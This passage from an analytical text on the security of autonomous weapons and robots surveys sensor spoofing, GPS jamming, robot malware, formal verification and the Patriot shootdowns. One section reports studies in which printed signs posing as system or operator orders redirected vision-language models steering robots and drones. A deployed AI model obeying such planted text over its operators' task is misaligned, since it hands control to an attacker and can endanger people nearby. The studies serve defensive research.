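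An attacker can deceive a lidar with a flat mirror and no electronics. Lidar computes distance as if light travelled in a straight line, so a mirror can make an object appear where there is none, or hide an object by sending the pulses elsewhere. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that mirrors disrupted object detection and triggered dangerous manoeuvres in Autoware, the open-source driving software. The researchers built their test framework in a simulator, using models based on measurements, so the evidence for the dangerous manoeuvres is weaker than the evidence for the lidar errors. The attack still deserves attention because shop windows and polished trucks reflect lidar pulses in the same way.

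### Patterns that fool cameras

A printed pattern can mislead a neural network because the network responds to combinations of pixels that people ignore. Researchers compute a pattern that makes a wrong answer more likely, print it, and place it in front of the camera.

FlyTrap, a recent project at the University of California, Irvine, put a pattern on an umbrella to attack drones that follow people. These drones judge their distance by how large the person appears in the picture. The pattern makes the tracking software draw too small a box around the person, so the drone flies close enough for someone to catch it. The researchers tried this on commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir.

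Attacks do not typically succeed against a whole system, however. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks against the sign recognition in commercial cars. Some attacks always worked against a particular function of a particular car, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign once they have detected it, so a pattern meant to hide the sign has to work in every frame. If frames are independent, a pattern that works in 95 per cent of them hides the sign throughout 20 frames only 36 per cent of the time.

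An attack's success rate per picture in the laboratory can therefore overstate the danger to a car that remembers what it has seen. That memory could also make the car more vulnerable to the opposite attack, because a false sign would need to fool the camera only once.

### Sound that disturbs gyroscopes and camera mounts

The gyroscope in a small drone contains a tiny vibrating mass. When the drone turns, the mass also swings sideways, and the chip converts this motion into a rate of turn. Sound at the right pitch can shake the mass in the same way when the drone is not turning. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) explains that a simple tone makes the reading swing between positive and negative values. As in jamming, the noise hides the real signal, here the drone's rotation, and the autopilot keeps correcting for turns that never happened.

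In the best-known study, from 2015, Yunmok Son and colleagues found that sound at certain pitches disturbed 7 of 15 gyroscope models. They then attacked two drones and crashed one of them in all 20 trials. They had built that drone themselves, as *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) notes, and had mounted the loudspeaker on it, about ten centimetres from the gyroscope. They calculated that a far more powerful source might work from almost 40 metres away, but they did not show this in flight. The study proves that the weakness exists but provides little evidence on whether someone on the ground could use it against a passing drone.

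*Banshee* (2026) describes an attack closer to spoofing, which uses sound to disturb the motorised mount that keeps a drone's camera steady. The attacker first measures how the mount responds, then adjusts the sound during the attack so that the camera drifts in a chosen direction. This made the tracking software lose its target or switch to another one. The paper demonstrates the attack on a commercial drone, whereas the earlier sound attacks in its comparison targeted drone controllers, smartphones and a toy car. If the software switched targets on an armed drone, the drone could hit a different vehicle from the one a person had approved.

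### Electronic warfare in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces used tens of thousands of small drones during their counteroffensive in the summer of 2023, but Russian jamming kept many of them from launching, according to Defense Update, a defence news site. The Ukrainians responded by switching off many functions that relied on satellite navigation and flying by camera instead. This made the drones more dependent on the radio link to the pilot, which the Russians could also jam.

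Electronic warfare also made guided weapons less accurate. Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers by GPS. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that about 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent did six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming and other electronic warfare. He did not say how many shells the percentages covered. Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post that year also put the rate below 10 per cent, so a steep fall is credible even if Patt's exact figures are unreliable.

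Such a fall shows why test results quickly become outdated in war. The shell had not changed, and repeating its original acceptance tests would presumably have given the same results as before.

A drone that loses its true position may also fly into another country. In August 2025 a drone crashed in a field in Estonia. The head of Estonia's security service said it might have been a Ukrainian drone that Russian interference had diverted from a target in Russia. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025. Belarus said that electronic warfare had sent drones off course, while the Polish government considered the incursion deliberate. The number of drones supports the Polish view, but a drone's path alone cannot show whether it strayed or was sent, because someone could have programmed the same route.

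### Defences and what they leave open

Each of the main defences deals with one part of the problem.

| Defence | How it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre between drone and pilot | Leaves no radio link to jam | The fibre can snag or break, and its length limits range |
| Antenna array that turns down reception from one direction | Weakens a jammer | Several jammers in different directions |
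| Encrypted or signed satellite signals | Let the receiver reject counterfeits | Jamming, and genuine signals rebroadcast with a delay |
| Meter for unusual radio power | Reveals jamming and crude spoofing | False signals only slightly stronger than the real ones |
| Check on the shape of the received signal | Can reveal a real signal beneath a false one | Reflections from buildings look similar |
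| Comparison with inertial sensors | Reveals sudden false movements | Slow shifts that resemble the sensors' own drift |

When Shepard and colleagues recommended signed signals, civil users were still years from getting them. The proposals at the time would have authenticated each GPS signal only once every five minutes. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 6 kilometres in that time. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a signed civil service since 2025, but it protects only receivers that check the signature.

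For lidar, Nagata and colleagues propose comparing the position from scan matching with one computed from inertial sensors alone. They report that this accurately detected spoofing, including their own attack, and reduced the resulting errors. The comparison depends on the accuracy of the inertial sensors. The accelerometer described earlier, with its error of 0.01 metres per second squared, would put the position 4.2 metres off after 29 seconds, which is as large as the error that *SLAMSpoof* caused. An attacker who shifts the position gradually can also exploit the same weakness that lets a drifting receiver pass the rejection test.

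Detecting an attack helps only if the machine can then continue by other means or stop safely. A delivery drone can land when it detects spoofing, but landing a drone in enemy territory effectively gives it to the enemy.

### Why jamming moves target choice on board

A strong enough jammer nearby can block any radio link, so designers try to build weapons that can finish a mission without a link. In the more limited version, a person marks the target and the drone's software follows it if the link fails. Lorenz Meier, the chief executive of Auterion, which makes such software, claimed a hit rate of 100 per cent in the software's first deployments in Ukraine, according to The Decoder. He put the rate at 20 to 40 per cent for manually flown drones that lose contact with their pilots. These are the company's own figures from early use, and Meier did not expect the 100 per cent rate to last.

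This arrangement does not help if the link fails before the pilot has found a target. The drone then either aborts the mission or chooses a target itself.

A Swedish test in January 2026 showed the second option. The drone, part of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors's ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) programme, used AI from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. It searched a snow-covered range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

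People still set the limits of the mission and pressed the button that started it, and a pilot stood by to take over. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* adds that the drone used a map drawn by people and stayed connected throughout. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and attack radar transmitters since the 1990s, so the drone was not the first weapon to select its own target.

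The drone completed the mission without using the link, although the link stayed up during the test. The test did not show how the drone performs against jamming, false signals or decoys, and one successful strike is weak evidence of reliability.

TechRadar suggests that a drone which needs no link is essentially immune to jamming. That is true of its control link, but its other inputs remain exposed. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes an Arctic strike demonstration with a similar design, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. Heavy fog challenged the software that detects targets. The drone estimated a target's distance from its apparent size:

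distance = focal length × assumed height / height in the image

If a decoy is 80 per cent as tall as the real vehicle, the drone will place it 25 per cent too far away. In the demonstration, individual estimates were off by 0.5 to 5 per cent, and a weighted average reduced the error to one or two metres. Averaging reduces random errors, but it would not correct the error caused by the decoy's height, which is the same in every picture.

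Scaleout also lists GPS drift among the sources of error, which suggests the drone relied at least partly on satellite navigation. When its camera loses sight of a target, the drone flies to the target's last known position and searches there. If someone spoofed the drone's GPS on the way, it could search the wrong place, and its ranking software would then choose from whatever it found there.

Cutting the data link lets a weapon keep working under jamming, lets one person launch several, and makes a drone harder to find because it sends no radio signals. Nordic Air Defence, another Swedish company, has built a half-kilogram interceptor, the K100XR, that operates autonomously by default and has an optional data link, according to Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor* (2026). It attacks other drones, so a mistaken choice of target is less likely to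 kill someone than with a weapon that attacks vehicles.

Losing the link mainly removes the operator's chance to correct the machine after launch. In the 320 seconds of the ALMA mission, a bus travelling at 36 kilometres an hour would cover 3.2 kilometres, so it could enter an area that was empty at launch. An operator with a working link could see the bus and call off the attack. An enemy with a jammer can defeat a drone that breaks off whenever the link fails, but a drone that continues has to rely on its own software to detect the bus.

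## Viruses, malware and takeover

Malware is hostile code on the machine itself. It stays there until somebody removes it, whereas a jammer's effect ends when the machine leaves the area or the jammer stops transmitting. Malware can stay inactive for weeks and then act when the enemy chooses.

### How hostile code reaches an offline machine

Vehicle computers were traditionally secure because they had no network connection and ran software that few outsiders understood, according to *HACMS*, a case study by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But even a robot without an internet connection exchanges data with other computers, because somebody has to load its maps, copy its recordings and fix its bugs. Malware can reach it the same way.

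A USB stick can carry a virus from one computer to another. Schneier on Security's *LitterDrifter USB Worm* (2023) describes how a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread through USB sticks in Ukraine and beyond in 2023. Ukraine's security service links the group behind it to Russia's Federal Security Service. The worm infected ordinary computers, but robots have USB ports too. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, uses one to store flight data, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017).

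A mechanic's laptop often has more access than a USB stick, because mechanics use it to read and change the robot's settings. If one laptop services five robots a day, an infection on it could reach a fleet of 40 in eight working days.

Attackers can also use software updates, since a robot has to accept new code from its manufacturer. The usual protection is a digital signature, a number that the manufacturer computes from the update with a secret key. The robot checks this number before it installs the update, and the check fails if anyone has changed the code since it was signed. The signature does not help if an attacker has stolen the key or altered the code before the manufacturer signed it. A supplier can also deliver a component with hostile functions built in. Many robots also have a short-range radio link, such as Bluetooth, which a nearby attacker can try to use.

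### What it can do there

Hostile code could affect the unmanned supply truck described earlier in at least five ways.

| Effect | Example on the truck | What the crew would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Copies its routes and video | Probably nothing |
| Disabling | Keeps the computer from starting | The truck does not move |
| Altering data | Moves a bridge on the stored map by 200 metres | Nothing until the truck misses the bridge |
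| Altering decisions | Raises the score an object needs to count as a person from 0.5 to 0.9 | Nothing until the truck fails to brake for someone |
| Taking control | Replaces the planner's steering commands with the attacker's | The truck leaves its route |

Altered data and decisions are silent faults, and they can be harder to find than accidental ones because an attacker can adjust them to stay below the alarm limits. On an armed robot, the rule "do not fire if a civilian is near" needs a distance for "near". If malware changed that distance from 50 metres to 5, the robot would still follow the rule, but the rule would no longer stop it from firing when a civilian was 10 metres away.

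How far an infection spreads depends on how the machine's computers are connected. Malware that copies files from a planning computer cannot steer the machine unless it can also reach the controls from there.

### The infection at Creech

In September 2011 malware turned up at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, in the ground "cockpits" from which American pilots flew Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan. Shachtman broke the story in Wired magazine with *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet*. He described the malware as a keylogger, a program that records every keystroke. Network security specialists told him that it had survived several attempts to remove it. The pilots kept flying their missions, and he reported no confirmed loss of classified information.

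The Air Force disputed parts of this account in a press release of 13 October, which appears in Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011). It said the program was a credential stealer, which collects login details, and not a keylogger. Its specialists had found the program on 15 September on portable hard drives approved for moving information between systems. The infected computers belonged to the ground system that supports drone operations but were separate from the flight controls, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force also said the malware could not send out data or video, but did not say whether it had been removed, as Nextgov's *Air Force disputes drone virus reports* (2011) noted.

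The accounts also conflict on who found the infection. The Air Force said its network defenders, the 24th Air Force, had detected it and alerted the base. Shachtman (2011), in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell*, reported that the base had known for two weeks and told nobody, and that the defenders learned of it from his article. If he is right, the organisation responsible for removing the malware lost two weeks.

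Neither account suggests that the malware affected a flight. The Air Force described the infected machines as stand-alone systems. Staff needed portable drives because these computers were off the network, and the malware travelled on the drives.

### Robots that could infect each other

On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness in two four-legged robots (Go2 and B2) and two humanoids (G1 and H1) made by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Owners use Bluetooth to connect a new robot to their Wi-Fi. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the robots encrypted the set-up messages with fixed keys, which Makris had already published in July, and did not properly check their contents. Anyone within Bluetooth range could therefore take complete control of a robot. An infected robot could also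 find and infect others nearby without human help.

This was a demonstration by researchers. The code they published as proof only restarts a robot, and IEEE Spectrum mentions no attack on anyone else's machine. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that any real spread would depend on how owners configure, update and use their robots. A simple model from the study of epidemics shows why. The average number of robots that each infected one goes on to infect is

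R = n × v × p

where n is the number of robots it comes near before somebody cleans it, v is the share of them that are vulnerable, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. With n = 5, v = 0.8 and p = 0.5, each robot infects two more and the outbreak grows. If owners install updates or switch off Bluetooth until only 30 per cent of the robots are vulnerable, R falls to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out after four robots on average.

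Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the patches and would distribute them soon. Makris warned that an attacker could block new software from being installed, so the patches may not help a robot that already carries malware. *CVE-2025-35027*, a record from Spain's cyber-security institute, INCIBE, rates one of the flaws at 7.3 out of 10, or "high". *CVE-2025-60250* (2025), from the US government's NIST, lists the fixed key as a separate weakness.

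Unitree's robots are also an example of weaknesses that come from the supplier. Makris had earlier found a backdoor (a hidden way in) in the company's Go1 model. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the security firm Alias Robotics, found that Unitree robots were sending data, possibly including sound and images, to servers in China without notifying their owners. Makris could not tell whether Unitree introduces such weaknesses on purpose or through carelessness. The risk of spying is much the same either way for a buyer such as the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2.

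### Malware in Ukrainian drones

Russian soldiers reprogram Ukrainian attack drones brought down by jamming, and some have complained that viruses from the drones damaged their computers and could reveal the soldiers' location, according to dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses*. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* reports that the malware could physically damage USB ports, block reprogramming, or allow remote hijacking of a drone that the Russians have put back into service.

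The evidence is thin. *Forbes*, a Euromaidan Press summary of a report in that magazine, cites a video on social media and a Reddit post about it. A burned-out port could also have a simpler cause, such as bad wiring. The claim is plausible because the drone's builder could carry out each step without difficulty. But even if it is false, Ukraine benefits if Russian soldiers believe it and leave captured drones alone.

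### What an enemy gains from a captured robot

There is better reason to believe that soldiers reuse captured drones, since the Russian complaints would make little sense otherwise. Lin and colleagues warned in 2008 that an enemy might be able to trap a robot and recover it intact, whereas capturing a tank or an aircraft usually means damaging it badly. The enemy could then copy the robot or reprogram it to attack its former owners.

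An enemy with an intact robot has time to take it apart and try to read its memory. If the memory holds the rules for when the robot may fire, the enemy can plan around them. For instance, fighters who learn that a robot holds fire near civilians could stay close to civilians. Reprogramming is worse, because the rules are stored as data or code, and anyone who can rewrite the memory can delete them.

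The memory may also hold the keys that protect the robot's radio link. Suppose an army has 200 robots, all using the same key, and each has a 1 per cent chance of capture in a given month. The chance that the enemy gets at least one robot, and with it a key to all 200, is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰

or about 87 per cent. If each robot has its own key, the enemy gets two keys in an average month and can use each against only one robot. Designers can also store keys in a chip that erases them when someone opens the case.

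Lin and colleagues identified drawbacks to two other protections. A "kill switch" lets the owner shut down a stolen robot, but an enemy who learns how to trigger it could shut down robots still in service. A robot could also defend itself against capture. Arkin has argued that robots can hold fire because they have no instinct for self-preservation, and this restraint is a major safeguard against killing civilians by mistake. But holding fire also makes a robot easier to capture, so Lin and colleagues concluded that designers may have to compromise between protecting civilians and preventing capture.

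### Robots that obey signs

Some newer robots use a vision-language model to plan their actions. Such a model takes instructions in ordinary language, so text in the camera picture can also act as an instruction. An attacker can therefore use a sign to influence the robot without access to its software. The sign works because the model reads it correctly, whereas the printed patterns described earlier make a network misinterpret the image.

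Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether a printed sign telling a small robotic vehicle to proceed could change an AI model's decision when another vehicle was in the way and the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o decided to proceed in 4.3 per cent of cases without a sign, 87.8 per cent with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5 per cent with the sign to one side. For a second model, InternVL, the corresponding figures were 17.4, 54.3 and 42.1 per cent. One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the risk of a collision if the vehicle moved forward, then gave the sign as a reason to think that moving was safe.

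The researchers scored these decisions on photographs from the vehicle's camera. They also used a computer search to find effective wording and colours, so a handwritten sign would probably do worse. In simulated flights, a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. When the researchers put a sign on the other roof labelling it safe, the drone landed there in 92 per cent of runs.

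In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) used simpler signs. They photographed a table where a robot arm was to place fruit in a blue basket, added one of 20 printed notes, and asked three models for a plan. They ran 1,800 such trials on each model. A harmless note wishing the reader a nice day never had the effect of an attack. The results table shows how often the attacker's notes succeeded, with and without three defences.

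| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second query to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Software that blots out all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. The most effective notes posed as orders from the system, the operator or a safety authority. They redirected GPT-4o and Gemini in 57 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on how the researchers worded the robot's task. In almost every successful attack, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the problem was that the model treated the text as authoritative.

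One group of signs tried to replace the sorting rule itself, for example by assigning fruit to the red basket. These never worked when the operator told the robot where to put the fruit. When the operator stated a general rule, such as "fruits go in the blue basket, vegetables in the green basket", they succeeded in 20 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and 38 per cent with Gemini. The researchers think an explicit rule gives the sign something to overwrite. This would be a serious weakness in an ethical rule that designers give to a language model as text. A rule in conventional code does not have this weakness, because the code does not take instructions from signs, but a sign could still mislead the perception software that supplies its facts.

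Both studies are laboratory demonstrations, and the arm never moved. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were several generations old when Samarakoon and colleagues published their results, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. Blotting out text would also stop a robot from reading signs it needs, such as a minefield warning. Burbano and colleagues make a similar point about road workers who direct traffic with signs.

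### A helicopter with mathematical proofs

The best evidence that engineers can contain an attack comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, written by researchers on the programme, reports that in 2013 its red team, professional hackers hired by DARPA, broke into the original software of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter and could have crashed the aircraft or sent it wherever they liked. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune.

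The Little Bird has a flight computer, which flies the aircraft, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs equipment such as the camera. The mission software was originally one large program. Boeing's engineers first moved it, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4, a small operating-system core. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the program into compartments that could exchange data only through specified channels. They then rewrote the critical compartments in a language that prevents common memory errors. They left the camera software, which they expected to have weaknesses, on ordinary Linux in its own compartment.

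The security of this design depends on the separation between compartments, which seL4 enforces. Researchers had proved, with each step checked by computer, that its roughly 10,000 lines of code meet their specification. They had also proved that, in a suitable configuration, no compartment can read or change another's data without permission, or gain more access than the designers gave it. Unlike tests, which cover only the cases someone tries, these proofs cover every possible sequence of inputs. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, the programme's founder, Kathleen Fisher, also lists proofs that the vehicle was protected against malformed and unauthenticated messages and would act on the authenticated ones it received.

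The red team then had six weeks to break in, with access to all the code and documents, and failed. DARPA next gave the team full control of the camera compartment, but they could not get out of it. In February 2017 they attacked the helicopter during a flight, using the camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation, and the safety pilot never had to touch the controls.

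The proofs assume that the encryption is sound and that the hardware behaves as the mathematics describes, which a flipped bit would violate. They do not cover jamming or leaks through the timing of operations. Nobody proved the whole helicopter secure, because the argument from seL4 to the complete system remained informal. The flight computer ran a commercial operating system without such proofs and relied on the mission computer to shield it. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, also assumed that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft. They saw no straightforward remedy if an attacker takes over that user's identity, which an enemy might do with keys from a captured machine.

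The walls between compartments also don't guarantee that the data passing through them is true. Hackers in the camera compartment could send false data to the mission software, which checks it but can reject only what looks wrong. This matters more on an armed robot. If its perception software ran in a weak compartment, an attacker there could delete a civilian from the list of detected objects without breaking through any wall, and the ethical governor, though safe in its own compartment, would then approve the shot.

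DARPA reports that it has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and that nobody has yet hacked the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a demonstration for the hacker conference DEF CON in which a red team hijacked a conventional quadcopter through its camera, while the HACMS version withstood the attack. DARPA paid for the work and has an interest in its success, but outsiders can check the central claim because seL4's code and proofs are public.

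Adoption seems to have been slow. Eight years after the flight, Collins Aerospace (2025) reported a first integration of seL4 into its drone mission software. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens drones protected only by the HACMS approach or only by a runtime monitor, a simple program that watches a more complex one.

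## Backups, human supervision and safe shutdown

No design prevents every fault or attack, so engineers also try to limit the harm a failing machine can do. They install duplicate parts, assign a person to supervise the machine, and program it to stop when it detects a problem. These safeguards prevent many accidents, but some failures get past each one.

### Sensors that vote

A computer with three sensors measuring the same thing can accept the reading that at least two share or, for a measurement such as speed, take the middle value. Any one sensor can then fail without making the result wrong. If there are only two sensors, like the vanes on the 737 MAX, a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is faulty.

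Suppose each sensor is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the failures are independent. The vote can go wrong only when at least two sensors fail together, and the probability of that is

3p² × (1 − p) + p³

where p is the failure rate of one sensor. For p = 0.01 this comes to 0.03 per cent, so the three together are wrong about a thirtieth as often as one alone. With middle values the true figure is better still, because two sensors that fail in opposite directions leave the correct reading in the middle.

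Backup sensors give less protection when a single cause can make them all fail. Suppose each of three sensors is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and one failure in ten comes from something that affects all three at once, such as ice, a power cut or a bug in shared code. These shared causes make all three wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. Independent failures add another 0.02 per cent, for a total of about 0.12 per cent, four times the rate if all failures were independent. Adding more sensors of the same type would barely reduce this total, because most of it comes from the shared causes.

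| | One sensor | Three sensors | Five sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1% | 0.030% | 0.001% |
| One failure in ten shared | 1% | 0.124% | 0.101% |

Going from three sensors to five cuts the vote's failure rate by a factor of 30 in the top row, but by less than a fifth in the bottom row. In the bottom row, no number of identical sensors can bring the failure rate below 0.1 per cent. A designer would do better to add one sensor of a different kind, with its own power supply. A repair can also stop a working vote from catching faults, as happened on the B-2 when technicians calibrated away the disagreement between its air-pressure sensors.

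Testing parts individually does not show how often a single cause will disable several of them. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives an extreme example from outside robotics. When the 2011 earthquake cut the power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, its backup diesel generators started as designed. Then tsunami waves more than 40 feet high topped the 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of the 13 generators. If each generator had independently had a one-in-ten chance of failing, the odds against losing at least 12 would have been about 85 billion to one. But the generators stood in low-lying areas, so one flood could reach nearly all of them.

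### The same flaw in every machine

A fleet is also a kind of backup, since one robot can take over when another breaks down. This works for worn gears but not for software bugs, because every robot runs a copy of the same code. Scharre describes how a shared bug made eight F-22 fighters lose all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. His source is a retired general's account on television, so the details may be inexact, but the mechanism is plausible.

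Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that risk depends on both the probability of a failure and what he calls damage potential, the harm a system can do before a person regains control. Damage potential depends on the weapon's power, how much ammunition it carries, how fast it attacks, how far it can travel and how long a person needs to intervene.

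He compares four weapons that attack radars and assumes that the same flaw makes all of them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each Harpy can hit only one target, but the operators may be unable to call back others already in the air. The other two weapons are drones that were hypothetical when he wrote. One asks for approval before each strike, so it might hit one wrong target, after which its operator can refuse the next request. The other needs no approval and can continue until it runs out of missiles.

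The argument can be put as a rough upper limit. If N drones carry M missiles each and make r strikes an hour, and it takes t hours for someone to stop them, the number of wrong strikes is at most

N × (the smaller of M and r × t)

If 20 drones carry six missiles each and can each strike twice an hour, they can make at most 10 wrong strikes before operators stop them after 15 minutes. If jamming keeps the operators from reaching them for eight hours, the limit rises to 120, even though the flaw and its probability are the same. These limits are pessimistic because they assume that every target is a wrong one. If the software confuses only one type of civilian radar with a military one, it does harm only where there are radars of that type.

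Scharre also claims that people are more resilient as a group, because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make the same mistake. This is true of slips of attention but less true of mistakes that come from training, since an army trains its crews alike. The best-documented failures of human supervision over an automated weapon involved mistakes that came from training.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

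At Dhahran in 1991, a Patriot battery did not fire when it should have. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and killed everyone aboard. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of operator vigilance after the shootdowns.

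In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to misidentify an object. The automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence a decision.

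On 24 March 2003 a Patriot battery classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would have threatened the battery itself. The transponder check that identifies friendly aircraft to friendly radars also failed. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the check "performed very poorly" and that many training exercises had shown the same weakness. According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and the operator accepted the classification and approved the shot. Hawley does not give the battery's mode, but he says the Army had relied on automatic operation since 1991.

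Commanders then ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave the commanders another chance to check the target. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to be prepared. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor's own seeker then locked onto the F-18 nearby.

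An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley argues persuasively that this was unfair, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. After 1991 the Army had shortened their training, staffed the batteries with less experienced people, and taught set drills more than judgement. An internal investigation criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question". Hawley had warned the Army about most of this in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he has an interest in showing that he was right, but the Army's investigators reached similar conclusions about trust and training.

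People are also bad at watching a screen for hours without incident and then reacting quickly. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, the operator has to notice that something is odd, work out what the computer is doing and decide whether to overrule it. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. After 35 years working on the Patriot, he was no longer sure what adequate training for the task would be.

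The voting calculation helps to explain why the human check failed. A supervisor adds protection only when he is right and the machine is wrong. If all he has is a symbol on a screen labelled "anti-radiation missile", and he has been trained to believe it, he will be wrong whenever the computer is, because their errors have a common cause.

An independent check can catch a machine's error. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. He was right; the system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov knew something about nuclear strategy that was not part of the computer's analysis, and he distrusted the new system. The Patriot crews had neither advantage, and they had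 very little time.

### Whether such accidents are avoidable

The shootdowns are relevant to the dispute between normal accidents theory and the research on high reliability organisations. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory from cases like the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Scharre's account, moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid its indicator light. A second valve stuck open, and its indicator failed. Several automatic safety systems came on within 13 seconds, but none corrected either valve. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours 20 minutes to discover the open one.

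Each of these small failures was preventable, but Perrow argues that nobody can foresee all their combinations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study high reliability organisations, counter that air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks are also complex and dangerous but rarely have accidents.

The loss of the Tornado supports Weick and Sutcliffe. The Army knew about the faulty identification check from exercises, and a more careful organisation would have repaired it or warned its crews. The loss of the F-18 is better evidence for Perrow, because the standby order was itself a safety measure. It was meant to prevent a repeat of the first accident, but it added a step whose effect depended on a mode set elsewhere, and it led to a new accident nine days after the first. Even so, one rehearsal of the new procedure might have revealed the problem.

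Hawley agrees with both sides. He calls such accidents normal in Perrow's sense, and he also writes that Patriot units never met the standard of a high reliability organisation. The two views are compatible, since the chance of at least one accident in n encounters is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance in a single encounter. If p is one in a million, a million encounters bring a 63 per cent chance of an accident. An organisation that makes each encounter ten times safer lowers this to about 10 per cent, but after ten million encounters it is back at 63. Good organisation makes accidents rarer, and heavy enough use makes one likely anyway.

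The Patriot's friendly-fire record in Iraq looks very different when measured per sortie than per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among 60 Patriot batteries, which shot down about one of these aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the possible encounters in the millions. But the batteries engaged targets only 11 times, and two of those targets were friendly. The Army's investigators called the rate per engagement unacceptable, though a pilot might accept the rate per sortie.

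After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That prevented further shootdowns of friendly aircraft, but getting permission often takes longer than the time available to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq happened to fire no more of these missiles. The Army later added more oversight to its firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the test script.

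### Runtime monitors and the Cruise robotaxi

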